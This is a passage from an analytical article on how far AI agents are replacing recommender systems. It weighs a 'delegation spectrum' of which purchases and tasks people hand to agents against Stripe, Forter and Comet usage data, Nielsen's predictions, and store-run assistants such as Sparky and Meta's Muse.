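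OpenAI's staff come closest to a documented case of replacement. For work, they had mostly stopped using ChatGPT, which answered questions and gave advice, and used an agent that did the work instead. But they pay nothing for it, know the technology well and share tips with each other. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors, do not consider the company's staff typical. They point out that adoption varies widely even among people with the same model, which suggests that it depends not only on how capable the model is but also on access to the right files, what managers expect and whether someone can check the results.

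Jeremy Yang and colleagues studied use of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025, a setting closer to ordinary consumer use. Johnston and colleagues summarise the results as showing broad early use, including for shopping, media and travel, and Stein notes that productivity and learning dominated. Even people who had chosen a browser with a built-in agent mostly used the agent for things other than buying.

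### The delegation spectrum

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose a "delegation spectrum" that runs from decisions an agent can make alone to those a person should make. Where a decision falls depends on the three factors mentioned earlier: whether the person can state their preferences, whether the agent can check the result, and how much is at stake. "Under $500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm" is a complete instruction, but someone looking for a dress for a friend's wedding may not have a preference for an agent to follow until they have tried some on. An agent can confirm that a battery has the right voltage, but not that a novel will move its reader. Buying the wrong $6 pack of batteries matters little, but a mistake over medical treatment may be permanent.

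Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate several decisions on these factors. Four of them show the range:

| Decision | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Choose family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
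| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Low stakes are not enough to make a decision easy to delegate. When an agent reorders printer paper, the last order specifies exactly what to buy, and a wrong delivery is cheap to return. Choosing a film is just as harmless, but the viewer may not know what they are in the mood for, and no program can check whether they will enjoy it.

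The other two ratings are more doubtful. A $500 flight counts as low-stakes, yet many tickets are non-refundable, and a traveller who arrives a day late may miss the event they were flying to. The insurance rating conflicts with the paper's rule that delegation works best when stakes are low. A morning news briefing has the same medium scores for preferences and checking, and much lower stakes, but gets a lower delegation rating than insurance. The insurance rating may reflect how much of the work of comparing policies an agent can do, but the table doesn't separate comparing policies from choosing one.

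### Comparing the spectrum with what people delegate

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, so it is useful to check them against usage data, in which flights do well. In early and mid-November, flights, accommodation and other travel were the largest category of agent spending on Stripe's systems, at more than 40 per cent. Travel is expensive, so its share of orders would be smaller. At Forter's average prices for travel and physical goods, 40 per cent of spending would be about a quarter of orders. That is still a large share, given that United has banned agents and Google's AI Mode does not yet complete flight bookings.

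Retail's share of agent spending rose to 63 per cent on Black Friday. This also partly fits the spectrum, because when someone is waiting for a particular television to drop below $400, software can check whether it has.

The evidence fits less well for cheap, routine purchases such as printer paper. If people mainly delegated these, agent orders should be smaller than average, but they are more than twice as large, and only 26 per cent of them cost less than $50. A few expensive orders pull up the average, and early users of agents may be richer than other shoppers. Another likely reason is that the spectrum leaves out how much work an agent saves, which is often least for the decisions that are safest to delegate. Reordering paper takes about a minute, and so does telling an agent to do it and approving the order. Comparing flights might take an hour, and a traveller who values that hour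 at $30 would gain from using an agent even with the $10 expected loss per booking in the earlier example.

We can learn little from shopping data about the other two decisions, choosing insurance and choosing a film. Forter gives average orders for travel, physical goods, digital goods and food delivery but not for insurance, possibly because the stores on its network don't sell any. Choosing a film on a streaming service produces no order, so order counts can't show whether an agent chose it. The Comet study does list media among people's uses of the agent, so at least some people use agents for entertainment.

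Programming fits the theory's claim that people delegate more when results are easier to check. Johnston and colleagues describe software as comparatively easy to verify, since a developer can run the program and its tests, and software is also where people have delegated most. But OpenAI's staff now give Codex research, planning and communication work too, which is harder to check. Once people have colleagues who use agents and a routine for reviewing the results, they may delegate decisions further along the spectrum than the theory's three factors would predict.

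### Whether recommenders are declining

Use of agents could grow quickly without reducing use of recommenders. The clearest signs that recommenders were declining would be people spending less time in ranked feeds and platforms spending less on ranking. Even then, someone would have to show that agents were the cause, because people might have left a feed for a chatbot or another feed.

In shopping, agents place too few orders to have taken many from stores' ranked pages. If every agent order in Manic's figure had replaced an order from a ranked page, and no agent had used a store's search results or recommendations, those pages would have lost 0.016 per cent of their orders. The real loss is smaller, because many agents work from the same ranked lists as people do, as in the earbuds purchase. Total online spending on Cyber Monday grew by 9.5 per cent, so the orders that people placed themselves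 almost certainly increased.

Chatbots are a more immediate competitor to recommenders. If half of shoppers ask an AI what to buy, some of them will skip the store's recommendations even though they place the order themselves. But Bain put chatbots' share of web traffic at less than 1 per cent, so most visits to stores in 2026 probably still began elsewhere.

Video and music platforms earn money from their users' attention, so counting orders is the wrong way to measure how far agents have replaced their recommenders. Feeds seem most exposed to agents that summarise the day's posts, because people who read a summary could spend less time scrolling.

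### Replacement, division or absorption

Jakob Nielsen, a longtime specialist in how people use software, argued in *Hello AI Agents* (February 2025) that people would deal only with their agent, which would visit websites for them. In the extreme case, he wrote, "human users will vanish from the web and many software applications". He thought it a mistake to judge agents by what they could do at the time. One user had reported that OpenAI's Operator could not finish an expense report, but Nielsen expected agents to manage such tasks within five years.

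His argument about progress has held up well so far. The best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 12 to about 85 per cent in two years. He also expected that by 2027 many professionals would have semi-autonomous helpers and "power users" would begin delegating personal chores, which fits both the Codex figures and the small number of people who shop with agents. His argument is weakest where he moves from what agents can do to what people will delegate to them. Fewer than 1 per cent of individual users had tried Codex in the month before the June 2026 figures, although OpenAI had already opened it to free accounts.

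Nielsen was also writing about page design, and his conclusion does not apply to ranking. If people stopped visiting websites, stores would have little need for attractive pages, but an agent choosing among a million products would still need a way to narrow them down. His own example of early replacement is an agent that scans the news each morning and writes a personal newsletter, so that its user no longer visits newspapers' websites. That agent still has to select stories by predicting what its user will want to read.

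Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect a division instead, in which agents take over routine purchases and travel while people keep choosing music, films and gifts. All five work for Spotify, which depends on recommending music, so the conclusion suits their employer. But their reasons do not depend on where they work, and Sun reaches a similar view of music and video. The usage data support the division between transactions and entertainment better than the finer distinctions within shopping. People already let agents make expensive purchases, and a service that learned someone's taste well enough could start playing music without offering a choice. Automatic playlists, which are recommenders, already do this to some extent.

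The companies that run recommenders may also absorb agents into their own services. Wahba cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2 per cent of Amazon's business. Walmart says people who use its assistant, Sparky, spend 35 per cent more per order than its average customer, and Home Depot has extended its assistant to all its stores. By comparison, Stripe's agent spending had reached only a little over $1 billion a year by the November sale.

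The comparison makes the stores' assistants look more successful than they are, because Amazon's $12 billion is for sales that its assistant influenced, while Stripe's figure is for orders that agents placed. Walmart's 35 per cent may also arise only because people with long shopping lists are more likely to ask for help. Still, a store's assistant has advantages over an outside agent, because it already has the customer's address, card and past orders, and the store has no reason to block it. It can also use the store's recommender to find products, so agent-placed orders could rise steeply without recommenders being used less.

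Absorption can also happen at the level of companies. Muse, which placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network, belongs to Meta, whose main business is showing advertisements in ranked feeds. Landymore reports that Muse is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover the agent's running costs by charging fees on its purchases. With so few purchases, those fees may not be enough, and the alternative Meta knows best is advertising. If Meta funded Muse that way, it would have the same reason to favour advertisers in the agent's choices as it has in its feeds.
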